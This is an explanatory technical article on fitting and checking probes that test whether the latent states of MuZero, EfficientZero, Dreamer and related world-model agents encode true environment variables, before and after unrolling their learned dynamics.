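# Probing the hidden states of MuZero, EfficientZero and Dreamer for true environment variables

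## The agents, their latent states and the question a probe answers

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring in reward, such as points in a video game. Some agents, including MuZero, EfficientZero and Dreamer, also learn a model of their environment. This model is a neural network that predicts what follows from an action, and the agent can use it to plan or to practice without playing the real game. An encoder network compresses what is on the screen into a long list of numbers called the latent state (many papers call it the hidden state), and a dynamics function computes the next latent state from the current one and an action. Nobody assigns a meaning to these numbers, such as the position of an object, and training can put anything into them that lowers the training error.

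In Pong, the Atari game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth, the game's memory holds the ball's exact coordinates, but the agent receives only images. A researcher can therefore test whether the latent state alone is enough to work out where the ball is. The researcher can then run the model ahead five steps, giving it five actions and no new images, while the real game goes through the same actions, and repeat the test on the final latent state. The results may differ because the ball's position could be clear in the state encoded from images but lost once the images stop. The position could also be preserved but stored in a different arrangement of numbers, so that a formula that works on the encoded state fails five steps later.

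Much depends on the loss, the error score that training drives down, and here the three agents differ a good deal.

### MuZero

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built MuZero at DeepMind out of three functions:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

MuZero's encoder $h$, which the paper calls the representation function, turns past observations into a latent state $s^0$. The dynamics function $g$ takes a latent state and an action, and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state. The prediction function $f$ takes a latent state and returns a policy (a probability for each action) and a value (an estimate of the total reward still to come). To pick a move, MuZero runs a tree search that applies $g$ and $f$ along many candidate sequences of actions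 and favours moves with high predicted total reward.

On Atari games, MuZero's encoder takes the last 32 colour frames, at 96 by 96 pixels, and the 32 actions that led to them. The stack of frames matters for Pong because a single frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. The encoder outputs a latent state of 9,216 numbers, arranged as a 6 by 6 grid with 256 numbers in each cell. For board games, the grid is the same size as the board.

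The superscript $k$ counts how often the model has applied $g$. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, add the real time to this notation, which makes comparisons easier to write down. In their version $s_{t+5}$ is the latent state that the encoder computes from the observation at time $t+5$, and $s_{t+5}^{(5)}$ stands for the same moment but comes from encoding the observation at time $t$ and then applying $g$ five times. A state of the type $s_{t+5}$ is an encoded latent, one of the type $s_{t+5}^{(5)}$ an unrolled latent, and unrolling is the repeated application of $g$ without new observations. (He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, write $z_t^5$ for the unrolled state, with the subscript marking the moment of encoding.)

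During training, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes its first moment, and unrolls the model for $K$ steps with the actions that the agent really took. Schrittwieser and colleagues used $K=5$. The loss, in the form that Guei and colleagues give it and with the value target spelled out, is

$$L = \sum_{k=0}^{K} l^p\big(\pi_{t+k}, p^{(k)}_{t+k}\big) + \sum_{k=0}^{K} l^v\big(v^{\text{target}}_{t+k}, v^{(k)}_{t+k}\big) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} l^r\big(u_{t+k}, r^{(k)}_{t+k}\big) + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

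The policy target $\pi$ records how often the tree search visited each action. The value target in board games is the final result. In Atari, it is the sum of the next ten rewards, discounted so that later ones count less, plus the search's estimate of the rewards after that. The reward target $u$ is the reward the game gave. The last term only keeps the network's weights small.

None of these terms compares anything with the screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues state that the hidden state need not retain enough information to reconstruct the observation or match the true state of the environment. This reflects the idea of value equivalence, that a model can give the right rewards and values without reproducing the environment in full. In Pong, the ball's position affects who will win the next point, so we would expect some trace of it in the latent state, but the background colour is irrelevant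 to the outcome. The loss does not determine how precise the ball's trace is or whether $g$ moves it as the real ball would move, and it applies no direct pressure past the fifth step.

### EfficientZero

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, built EfficientZero on top of MuZero for a setting in which the agent gets only about two hours of game time. They argue that MuZero's training signals are too thin for that. The reward is a single number, and often zero. The value target leans on the network's own estimates, which makes it noisy, and the policy target is itself a product of the search. Their main remedy is a consistency loss, which uses the encoded latent of the next moment as a target for the unrolled one:

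$$L_{\text{cons}} = -\cos\Big(\text{sg}\big(P_1(s_{t+1})\big),\; P_2\big(P_1(s^{(1)}_{t+1})\big)\Big)$$

The encoder turns the observation at time $t$ into a latent state, and $g$ advances that state by one step. The encoder also turns the real observation at time $t+1$ into a latent state. Both the unrolled and the encoded state pass through a small network $P_1$, and the unrolled one then passes through a second small network $P_2$. The loss falls as the two outputs point in more similar directions. The marker sg (stop-gradient) means that training adjusts only the unrolled side, since the encoded state probably describes the real observation more accurately. Ye and colleagues apply this loss over five unrolled steps with a weight of 2, against 1 for the policy loss and 0.25 for the value loss.

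The loss compares the latent states after $P_1$ and $P_2$ have transformed them, and the cosine ignores the length of the two outputs. A low consistency loss therefore brings encoded and unrolled latents closer together without making them numerically equal. The loss alone also does not make the encoder keep the ball's information, because the states would still agree with each other if the encoder dropped the ball from every observation. The loss pushes $g$ to carry forward whatever the encoder does keep.

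EfficientZero also changes the reward prediction, which Ye and colleagues explain with an example from Pong. If a player stands still while the ball flies past, it is hard to predict the exact frame in which the point will be lost, but easy to see that it will be lost soon. EfficientZero therefore predicts the value prefix, the running sum of discounted rewards, instead of the reward at each step. An LSTM (a recurrent network with its own memory) makes this prediction by reading the unrolled latents in order. Some of the agent's information about the timing of a reward may therefore be in the LSTM's memory, outside the latent state. A third change corrects the value targets for old recordings and adds no new kind of term to the loss.

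EfficientZero's network is smaller than MuZero's. It takes four frames as input, spaced four frames apart, and its latent state is a 6 by 6 grid with 64 numbers per cell, or 2,304 numbers in total.

### Dreamer

Dreamer has gone through several versions. In the third, DreamerV3, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, split the latent state into a recurrent part $h_t$ and a stochastic part $z_t$. The letter $h$ has nothing to do with MuZero's encoder here. Three of the model's equations matter most:

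$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t), \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$$

The recurrent state $h_t$ is a memory that the network updates from the previous latent state and action. The encoder combines $h_t$ with the current observation $x_t$ and outputs a probability distribution, from which the model draws $z_t$. A separate network, the dynamics predictor, outputs its own distribution for $z_t$ from $h_t$ alone. Benfeghoul, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *When in Doubt, Think Slow*, use the standard statistical terms "posterior" for the encoder's distribution and "prior" for the dynamics predictor's. An encoded latent in Dreamer is therefore $h_t$ together with a $z_t$ drawn from the posterior, while an unrolled latent uses a $z_t$ drawn from the prior. The current observation enters the encoded latent only through $z_t$, so $h_t$ by itself contains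 only what the network has stored or predicted from earlier steps.

Hafner and colleagues train this model with a prediction loss (weight 1), a dynamics loss (weight 1) and a representation loss (weight 0.1). The prediction loss covers the reward, a flag for whether the episode continues, and the reconstruction of the observation by a decoder network that takes $h_t$ and $z_t$ as input. The dynamics and representation losses both measure how far the posterior departs from the prior, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

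$$L_{\text{dyn}} = \max\big(1, \text{KL}[\text{sg}(q) \parallel p]\big), \qquad L_{\text{rep}} = \max\big(1, \text{KL}[q \parallel \text{sg}(p)]\big)$$

The dynamics loss adjusts only the prior, moving it towards the posterior so the model gets better at predicting what the next image will add. The representation loss adjusts only the posterior, moving it more weakly towards the prior, which discourages the encoder from recording details the model cannot predict. Both losses switch off when the divergence is below 1 nat (a unit of information), which guards against a state that is easy to predict only because it contains little information.

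The dynamics loss serves roughly the same purpose as EfficientZero's consistency loss, but over a single step. In training, $h_t$ is computed from a $z_{t-1}$ that the encoder drew using the real observation, so each comparison tests a one-step prediction. When Dreamer unrolls further, it feeds its own predictions back in, and no loss term compares the resulting states with later observations. Dreamer's actor, the network that chooses actions, still learns from these states, in imagined sequences that start from recorded experience. In the real environment, the actor picks its action directly from the encoded latent state, without search.

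The main difference from MuZero is that Dreamer is trained to reconstruct its observations. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), which presents a variant of Dreamer without reconstruction, the pixel loss forces all information about the observations through the hidden state. In practice, the loss may not achieve this. *R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) argues that large areas such as the background dominate a pixel loss, so a model can spend its capacity there and neglect a small object that decides the task. The ball in Pong, for example, covers only a few pixels. If Dreamer blurred it away, the reconstruction error would rise very little, though the reward predictions might be worse.

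TD-MPC2 (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) is a related agent for simulated robots and similar tasks. It learns to predict reward, value and its own next latent state. It has no reconstruction term, so its training objective is closer to EfficientZero's than to Dreamer's.

| Agent | What lowers the loss | What ties unrolled latents to later observations | Reward for reconstructing the observation |
|---|---|---|---|
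| MuZero | Correct policy, value and reward at each unrolled step | Only those same targets, over 5 steps | None |
| EfficientZero | Correct policy, value and value prefix; unrolled latents that resemble encoded ones | The consistency loss, over 5 steps | None |
| Dreamer (V3) | Correct observation, reward and continuation flag; a prior and posterior that agree | The divergence between prior and posterior, one step at a time | Yes, through the decoder |
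| TD-MPC2 | Correct reward and value; unrolled latents close to encoded ones | Squared distance to the encoded latent, over a short stretch | None |

### Probes and decoders

A ground-truth variable is a quantity that the researcher takes from the simulator or the game's memory rather than from the agent. In Pong, it could be the ball's coordinates and velocity, the heights of the two paddles, or the score. In Go, it could be the colour of the stone on each point of the board. To test for such a variable, the researcher runs the trained agent, saves its latent states and the true values at the same moments, and fits a small model, called a probe, to predict the values from the latent states. The agent's weights stay frozen.

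Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed the method for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compare probes to thermometers, since a probe takes a reading at some point in the network and must never influence the network. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the use of probes on language models, where the variable is usually some linguistic property.

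A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the latent state's numbers plus a constant, $\hat y = w \cdot s + b$. For MuZero on Pong, a linear probe for the ball's height would have 9,216 weights, one per number. If the variable is a category, such as empty, black or white, the probe computes one such sum per category and converts the sums into probabilities. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network with at least one hidden layer, so it can also find variables that the latent state encodes nonlinearly. However, as *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) points out, a larger probe may learn the task itself, and a good score then reflects the probe more than the network under study. For example, if the latent state were simply a copy of the screen, a large enough probe could find the ball in it, but the result would reveal little about the agent. This is one reason probe scores need controls.

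A linear probe measures whether a variable is present in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Alain and Bengio describe probes more broadly, as a way to ask whether a given part of a model contains any information about some factor, but their own discussion suggests the narrower reading. By the data processing inequality, a later layer cannot hold more information about the input than an earlier one, yet they found that linear probes do better on later layers. They illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the raw bytes of the image file. The bytes hold more information, but only the photograph would help someone escape the lion. If a probe fails, the variable may be missing or only hard to extract.

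The same inequality also limits unrolling. MuZero's unrolled latent is a function of the encoded latent and the chosen actions, so it cannot contain more information about the ball's future position than they do. If the encoder recorded the ball's position but nothing about its direction, no dynamics function could reliably predict where the ball would be five steps later.

Unlike a probe, a decoder reconstructs the whole observation from a latent state, and the researcher checks whether the picture shows the ball. The picture shows many things at once, but it usually yields no score for any particular variable, and it can have a low pixel error even when the ball is missing. It also matters when the decoder was trained. Ye and colleagues froze EfficientZero before fitting a decoder to it, so their decoder, like a probe, did not change the agent. Guei and colleagues trained the decoder jointly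 with MuZero by adding a reconstruction term to the loss above, so their pictures come from a somewhat different agent from the original, one trained partly to reconstruct observations.

Probes also work on model-free agents, which have no learned dynamics function and learn their policy or values directly from interaction with the environment. Schrittwieser and colleagues turned MuZero into such an agent for a comparison on the game Ms. Pacman. They removed the search and replaced the loss with Q-learning, in which the network estimates the future reward of each available action. This network still turns images into internal vectors, and a researcher can test those for the position of a ball or a ghost, just as with an encoded latent. However, the five-step version of the Pong test can't be run on a model-free agent because it has no dynamics function to unroll.

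## How a probe is fitted and checked before and after unrolling

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, describe a full procedure for fitting probes to DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, a model that learns to predict its own next latent state without using rewards. For each of three simulated control tasks, they recorded 1,000 episodes of 100 steps and stored the image, action and simulator state at every step. The tasks were swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a moving cart (CartPole) and touching a target with a two-jointed arm (Reacher). They then ran the frozen models over the recordings and saved the latent states.

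A probe's score depends partly on who plays during the recording. A good Pong player keeps its paddle level with the ball, so a probe for the ball's height could score well on a latent state that encodes only the paddle's height. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider recorded random actions with occasional energetic bursts, which spreads the data over many positions and speeds and weakens such correlations.

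The next step is to divide the data. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider fitted their probes on 80% of the episodes and tested them on the other 20%, keeping each episode whole. If they had shuffled individual frames, the training set would often have contained a frame adjacent to a test frame, with almost the same latent state and label. A probe could then do well by memorising the adjacent frame. The leak is worse for anything that stays fixed throughout an episode, such as the layout of a maze, because every training frame from that episode has the same label as the test frame.

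The usual linear probe is ridge regression. Put the training latents in the rows of a matrix $Z$ and the true values in a vector $y$, and subtract the averages from both. The probe's weights are

$$\hat w = (Z^\top Z + \lambda I)^{-1} Z^\top y$$

The penalty $\lambda$ pulls the weights towards zero. With $\lambda = 0$ the fit is ordinary least squares, which Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used, and with a very large $\lambda$ the probe predicts close to the average label for every frame. The penalty matters a great deal for MuZero's hidden state of 9,216 numbers, because least squares can usually fit the training labels exactly, even random ones, when a probe has more weights than training frames. It is safest to choose $\lambda$ using a few episodes set aside from the training data, never the test episodes.

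The nonlinear probe in the same study is a network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and training stops once the error on a validation set no longer falls. Both probes receive inputs rescaled to mean zero and variance one. Because 359 degrees and 1 degree are nearly the same direction, separate probes predict the sine and cosine of each angle, and the researchers compute the angle from the two. For LeWM on images, they also fit a probe to three consecutive latents. This probe can compute velocity by comparing positions, so its success does not imply that any single latent contains the velocity.

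### Scores

For a continuous variable the standard score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

computed on the held-out episodes, where $\hat y_i$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar y$ the average true value. Negative values should stay in the results, since rounding them up to zero would hide a probe that does worse than guessing the average. The denominator depends on the recording. If a trained agent holds the pole upright the whole time, the angle hardly varies, and an error of two degrees costs far more $R^2$ than it would in random play.

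Accuracy misleads for discrete variables when one category dominates. If most points of a Go board are empty, a probe that always answers "empty" is usually right and has found no stones. The F1 score for one category avoids this:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of black stones the probe found, $FP$ the number of points it wrongly labeled black, and $FN$ the number of black stones it missed. A probe that finds 60 of 100 black stones and wrongly labels 20 other points black has an F1 of $120/180$, or 0.67. The probe that always predicts "empty" has an F1 of 0. Researchers usually average F1 over the categories.

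Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider report a third kind of score, the probe's mean absolute error as a percentage of a control's error. The control is the same kind of network trained on shuffled labels and tested on the real ones. Because the shuffled labels are unrelated to its input, the control can do little better than guess a typical value, so 100% means roughly "no information". *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geography in language models, subtracts the same kind of ratio from one and averages the control over ten shuffles to reduce the effect of any one lucky shuffle.

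These percentages look worse than the corresponding $R^2$ because $R^2$ uses squared errors. If the probe's error is 20% of the control's and the two sets of errors have similar distributions, its squared error is about 4% of the control's, which gives an $R^2$ of about 0.96.

### What the controls rule out

A high score on its own does not reveal whether the agent's training had anything to do with it. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, ran the three most common controls on the Atari game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The world models were IRIS, which turns each image into 16 discrete codes and predicts the next ones with a transformer, and DIAMOND, which generates the next frame by gradually removing noise. Zhang fitted ridge probes with $\lambda = 1$ to 10,000 frames, with these results for the best layer:

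| Input to the linear probe | Ball, horizontal ($R^2$) | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The control probe, fitted to raw pixels, shows how much can be recovered without an encoder. In Breakout it recovers the paddle and the score almost perfectly, so equally good results for IRIS and DIAMOND are no evidence that their training organised this information. The ball is a better test, because probes on the models recover it far more accurately than the pixel probe does.

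An untrained network has the same architecture as the trained agent but random weights. Random layers can preserve much of the image, so if a probe does as well on them as on the trained agent, its accuracy comes from the architecture and the probe. In Zhang's experiment, the probe did badly on the untrained network even for the paddle, which could be decoded from the pixels, so the pixels were the harder baseline to beat. Comparing the trained agent with the untrained network alone would have made decoding the paddle look like a result of training.

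Training a probe on shuffled labels helps rule out chance and overfitting. With a suitable penalty, such a probe should score near 0, since it can always predict the average label. The values around −0.5 suggest that Zhang's probes fitted noise, which casts some doubt on the raw-pixel scores for the ball too. A 64 by 64 colour image has 12,288 numbers, while five-fold cross-validation on 10,000 frames leaves only 8,000 frames for training. A stronger penalty or more frames might have raised the pixel score for the ball, perhaps considerably. The models probably do score higher than the pixels, but it is uncertain by how much.

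Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's control is a weaker check on overfitting. They use the same control error for every model, which makes the percentages comparable between models. But the control's input is the true state, which has three to six numbers, so it does not test how much noise a probe could memorise from Dreamer's latent state, which has 1,536 numbers in their version.

Elapsed time can also inflate a probe's accuracy. Points in Breakout only go up, so a probe could guess the game score fairly well from a latent state that recorded only elapsed time. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models, where a probe could succeed by detecting a state's position in a chain of reasoning. Its control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. The equivalent control for a game would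 shuffle the game scores among frames from the same time step of different episodes, and a probe that beats it must be using more than elapsed time.

### Why a gap between linear and nonlinear probes is ambiguous

Suppose a linear probe for the ball reaches an $R^2$ of 0.6 and a small neural network probe reaches 0.9. The difference may come from a nonlinear code in the latent state or from the neural network's own computation.

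Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can do by itself. They probed ELMo, a language network, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them word by word. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

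Their linear probe reached 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5, so the added layer mostly improved the probe's ability to memorise. With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, the network reached 97.2% on parts of speech and 80.6% on the random tags. Dropout, the most popular way of limiting a probe's complexity, did not reliably improve selectivity.

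Hewitt and Liang also found that a linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on an untrained network, against 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. By accuracy alone, training seems to have added almost nothing. Selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words. They compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on skill as well as materials, rather than to thermometers, as Alain and Bengio did.

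A nonlinear probe can also score higher because it reads information that a linear probe misses. In the same study, nonlinear probes correctly identified which word another word depends on 93.9% of the time, against 89.0% for the simpler probe, and Hewitt and Liang think some of this information is not available to the simpler probe. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed this clearly by passing the true state of CartPole through a fixed, invertible nonlinear transformation, which destroys no information. The linear probe then did poorly, while the nonlinear one reached an $R^2$ of 1.

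Zhang subtracts the linear probe's $R^2$ from the nonlinear probe's and calls the difference the "selectivity gap", which differs from Hewitt and Liang's selectivity. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, the linear probe for the ball scored −0.27 and the nonlinear one 0.91. Part of this gap must come from a poorly chosen penalty, because a well-tuned ridge probe would not fall far below 0. A small gap does not prove that the code is linear either. For the ball's vertical position in IRIS, the two probes scored 0.58 and 0.59, so both failed to explain about 40% of the variance.

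Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes. They define probing as estimating how much information a representation holds about a variable. Every probe gives a lower bound on that amount, and the best-performing probe gives the tightest bound, so they recommend using the strongest probe available. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the probe "learned the task", because it could not have succeeded without the information. The argument is sound for deciding whether the information is present, but it does not settle how easily a probe can extract it. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the field needs a proper definition of ease of extraction.

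Belinkov recommends different measures for different purposes, such as the probe's complexity when the question is how easily information can be extracted. He also notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to apply them elsewhere. In a game, the nearest equivalent of a word is probably the episode. A researcher could give each episode a random label, but if whole episodes are held out for testing, no probe could predict their labels. Splitting by episode therefore blocks much of the memorising that Hewitt and Liang worried about. A large probe can still compute things the agent never computed, so a sensible study would report results for several probe sizes and run the same sizes on the pixels.

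### Two tests on unrolled latents

Probing the encoded states does not test the dynamics function. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave a planner the true CartPole simulator as its model, then added noise to the simulator's predictions. The $R^2$ of probes on the encoded states stayed at 1 while the planner's reward fell.

To test the dynamics function, the researcher pairs the latent state reached by $k$ steps of unrolling from time $t$ with the true values at time $t+k$. The researcher can then use a transferred probe, which keeps the weights it learned on encoded latents, or a refitted probe, which learns new weights from unrolled latents at the same depth $k$, again on training episodes only. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used transferred probes to draw the predicted path of the pole. They also compared unrolled and encoded latents without a probe, using a measure they call latent rollout consistency.

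A constructed example shows how the two tests can disagree. An object has a position $p$ and a constant velocity $v$, and the true rule is $p' = p + v$. The agent's latent state is the pair $(p, v)$, but its dynamics function has learned $p' = p + 0.9v$. If the object starts at $p = 0$ with $v = 1$, after five steps it is at 5, while the unrolled latent is $(4.5, 1)$. The best position probe on encoded latents returns the first number, so it gives 4.5 when transferred to the unrolled latent.

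A probe refitted at depth five, on many episodes with different starts, learns to add half of the second number of the latent to the first, because the true position is $p + 5v$ and the first number is $p + 4.5v$. For the start above this gives $4.5 + 0.5 \times 1 = 5$, and it is exact for every other start. The dynamics function has changed how the latent encodes the position, but the latent still contains all the information. The starts have to vary, because with a single start any formula that outputs 5 would look perfect. At depth $k$ the correction is $0.1k$ times the velocity, so each depth needs its own refitted probe.

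A refitted probe can also overstate how well the dynamics function predicts. If the dynamics function returns $(p, v)$ unchanged, the refitted probe learns to compute $p + 5v$ and scores perfectly, even though the probe makes the whole prediction itself. The table compares four dynamics functions, assuming that the starting $p$ and $v$ are independent standard normal variables.

| Learned dynamics | Latent after five steps | Transferred probe, $R^2$ | Refitted probe, $R^2$ |
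|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | $(p + 5v,\; v)$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Moves the object 10% too slowly | $(p + 4.5v,\; v)$ | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Does nothing | $(p,\; v)$ | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Moves 10% too slowly and loses the velocity after one step | $(p + 0.9v,\; 0)$ | 0.35 | 0.64 |

The refitted probe scores lower only in the last row, which is the only case where information is lost. The transferred probe's score distinguishes the correct function from the one that does nothing, but it barely changes with the 10% error because most of the variation in the final position is still predicted correctly. It therefore helps to report the average error in physical units alongside $R^2$.

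### The most an unrolled latent can contain

The data processing inequality, which limits what an unrolled latent can hold, also supplies a reference for the refitted probe. Write $X$ for the encoded latent together with the $k$ chosen actions, $U$ for the unrolled latent and $Y$ for the true variable at time $t+k$. In a deterministic model such as MuZero, $X$ fixes $U$. With $I$ for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, it follows that

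$$I(Y; X) = I(Y; X, U) = I(Y; U) + I(Y; X \mid U) \;\geq\; I(Y; U)$$

The term $I(Y; X \mid U)$ is the information about $Y$ lost in unrolling, and it can't be negative. The bound also holds for Dreamer, which draws random numbers while it unrolls, because those draws carry no information about what the real environment will do.

The right reference is therefore a probe that receives the starting latent and the actions and predicts the variable $k$ steps later. In the example, it reaches an $R^2$ of 1 for all four dynamics functions. If the refitted probe matches it, unrolling has lost no information that a probe of that kind could use. The reference needs the actions as input because in a real game they affect where objects end up, and a probe refitted to the output of a dynamics function that ignored them would score below the reference.

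The bound applies to information, and a linear probe's score can exceed it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines usable information as what a restricted class of predictors can extract, and shows that the $R^2$ of linear regression is a special case. Computation can increase usable information. The paper's example is an encrypted message, which contains as much information as the plain text but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. Similarly, if the object in the example bounces off a wall, its final position is no longer a weighted sum of $p$ and $v$. A linear reference probe would fail, but a dynamics function that had learned to model the bounce would produce a latent from which a linear probe could read the position. If a linear probe scores higher after unrolling than the linear reference, that is evidence that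 the dynamics function has computed something useful. To estimate how much information was available, the reference should be as strong a probe as the data allow, as Pimentel and colleagues recommend.

Chance lowers the ceiling for every probe. If $S$ is the complete true state at the start and $A$ the actions, then the best possible score for predicting $Y$ is

$$R^2_{\max} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid S, A)\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

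If a random serve accounts for half of the variance in where the ball will be five steps later, a probe on the unrolled latent can't be expected to exceed an R² of 0.5, however good the model is. A probe on the latent encoded from the image at that later step can score higher, because the image shows where the serve went. A drop in score from encoded to unrolled latents may therefore be due to randomness in the environment rather than a fault in the dynamics function. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider avoided this problem by choosing deterministic tasks.

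### Feature maps and recurrent states

For MuZero's grid, the simplest approach is to join all the cells into one long input. Averaging over the 36 cells leaves only 256 numbers, but it loses which cell was active, and that may be what reveals the ball's position. For board games, where each cell corresponds to a point on the board, it is better to use a single small probe that reads one cell at a time with the same weights everywhere. All the points from all the positions in a game then have to stay on the same side of the split. The untrained-network control is especially important for grids because convolutional layers keep things roughly where they were in the image, so even with random weights the active cells can reveal an object's position.

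The current image reaches Dreamer's latent state only through $z_t$, so a researcher can measure the image's contribution by comparing a probe on $h_t$ alone with a probe on both $h_t$ and $z_t$. In the version that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested, $h_t$ has 512 numbers, and $z_t$ has 1,024 that represent categorical choices. They gave the probe the probabilities of those choices instead of a random draw, which would add noise.

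When Dreamer unrolls, each step depends on the previous random draw, so the same start and actions can lead to different latents. To measure rollout consistency, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider ran 500 unrolled sequences from each start and averaged them. Averaging removes noise from the draws but can blend two distinct futures into one that would never happen, such as a ball halfway between two possible serves. A transferred probe was trained on the posterior's probabilities, and the prior's are likely to be less sharp because they are computed without the image. Some of the probe's errors may come from this difference alone.

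Most research groups write their own code for fitting and checking probes. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) presents WorldModelLens, an open-source library that gives different world models a common interface. Each model needs an adapter that can encode an observation, advance the latent state, supply an initial state and draw a sample. The library can store latents from real or imagined sequences and fit linear, ridge or logistic probes with a test against shuffled labels. Its stratified cross-validation balances the categories across folds but does not by itself keep each episode within one fold. It has adapters for TD-MPC2, IRIS and three versions of Dreamer, among others, but not for MuZero or EfficientZero. Challagundla and colleagues describe it as alpha software, and some adapters rebuild an architecture without loading the published weights. Their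 only detailed demonstration uses I-JEPA, an image model that takes no actions.

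## What MuZero's loss requires of the latent state, and the MountainCar test

The theory of value equivalence describes how inaccurate a model like MuZero's can be about its environment while still predicting values correctly.

### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from a single step of lookahead. Take a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state. The Bellman operator turns $v$ into a new function,

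$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\big]$$

where $\pi$ chooses the action $A$, $S'$ is the state that follows, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A model has its own rewards and its own next states, and therefore its own version of this operator. Two models are value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions, if the operator gives the same result in both for every policy and function in those sets.

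As the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models qualify, until only the exact model of the environment remains when the sets include all policies and all functions. Grimm and colleagues also give an upper bound on the degrees of freedom that remain for smaller sets. In an environment with seven states and two actions, the table of transition probabilities has 84 degrees of freedom. Two policies that differ in every state, combined with four independent functions, leave at most 42. The same policies with seven independent functions leave none.

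*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) relaxes this by considering only the policies' real value functions. A model is properly value equivalent for a set of policies if each policy has the same value in the model as in the environment, from every state. Many models can meet this condition, even when the set contains every policy. If the background of an image never affects any policy's value, for example, a model can give it any behaviour. Planning does not suffer, because if a model is properly value equivalent for all deterministic policies, a policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the real environment.

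Such a model can also be wrong about relevant parts of the environment, such as how the agent moves. In a small four-room gridworld, Grimm and colleagues sampled a properly value equivalent model and followed the best policy in it. The agent moved diagonally in the model, and although such moves are impossible in the real environment, the model still gave every policy its correct value.

*Proper Value Equivalence* shows that, under a smoothness assumption, a simplified version of MuZero's loss is an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence. The bound covers only the policy that collected the data, whereas the guarantee of optimal planning requires proper value equivalence for all deterministic policies. The simplified loss also leaves out the policy term.

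Strictly, the theory does not cover the encoder, because it takes the states as given and describes only the model's rewards and transitions. He et al. connect it to the encoder by noting that properly value equivalent models amount to a kind of state abstraction. Such an abstraction may merge two states if every action has the same value in both, under each policy in the set.

### A corridor with seven positions

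A constructed example shows what each part of MuZero's loss contributes. An agent walks along a corridor with positions −3 to 3, moving one position left or right at a time. Reaching either end gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount is 0.9. With the best play from each position:

| Position | Value | Best move | Value after one step right | Rewards for two steps right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
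| −2 | 1 | Left | 0.9 | 0, 0 |
| −1 | 0.9 | Left | 0.81 | 0, 0 |
| 0 | 0.81 | Either | 0.9 | 0, 0 |
| +1 | 0.9 | Right | 1 | 0, 1 |
| +2 | 1 | Right | 0 (episode over) | 1 (episode over) |

Positions −1 and +1 have the same value. If the training loss included only the value predicted from the encoded latent, the encoder could map both positions to the same latent state. That state would encode the distance to the nearest end but not the side of the corridor. A linear probe for position would then get an R² of 0 if the agent visited both sides equally often.

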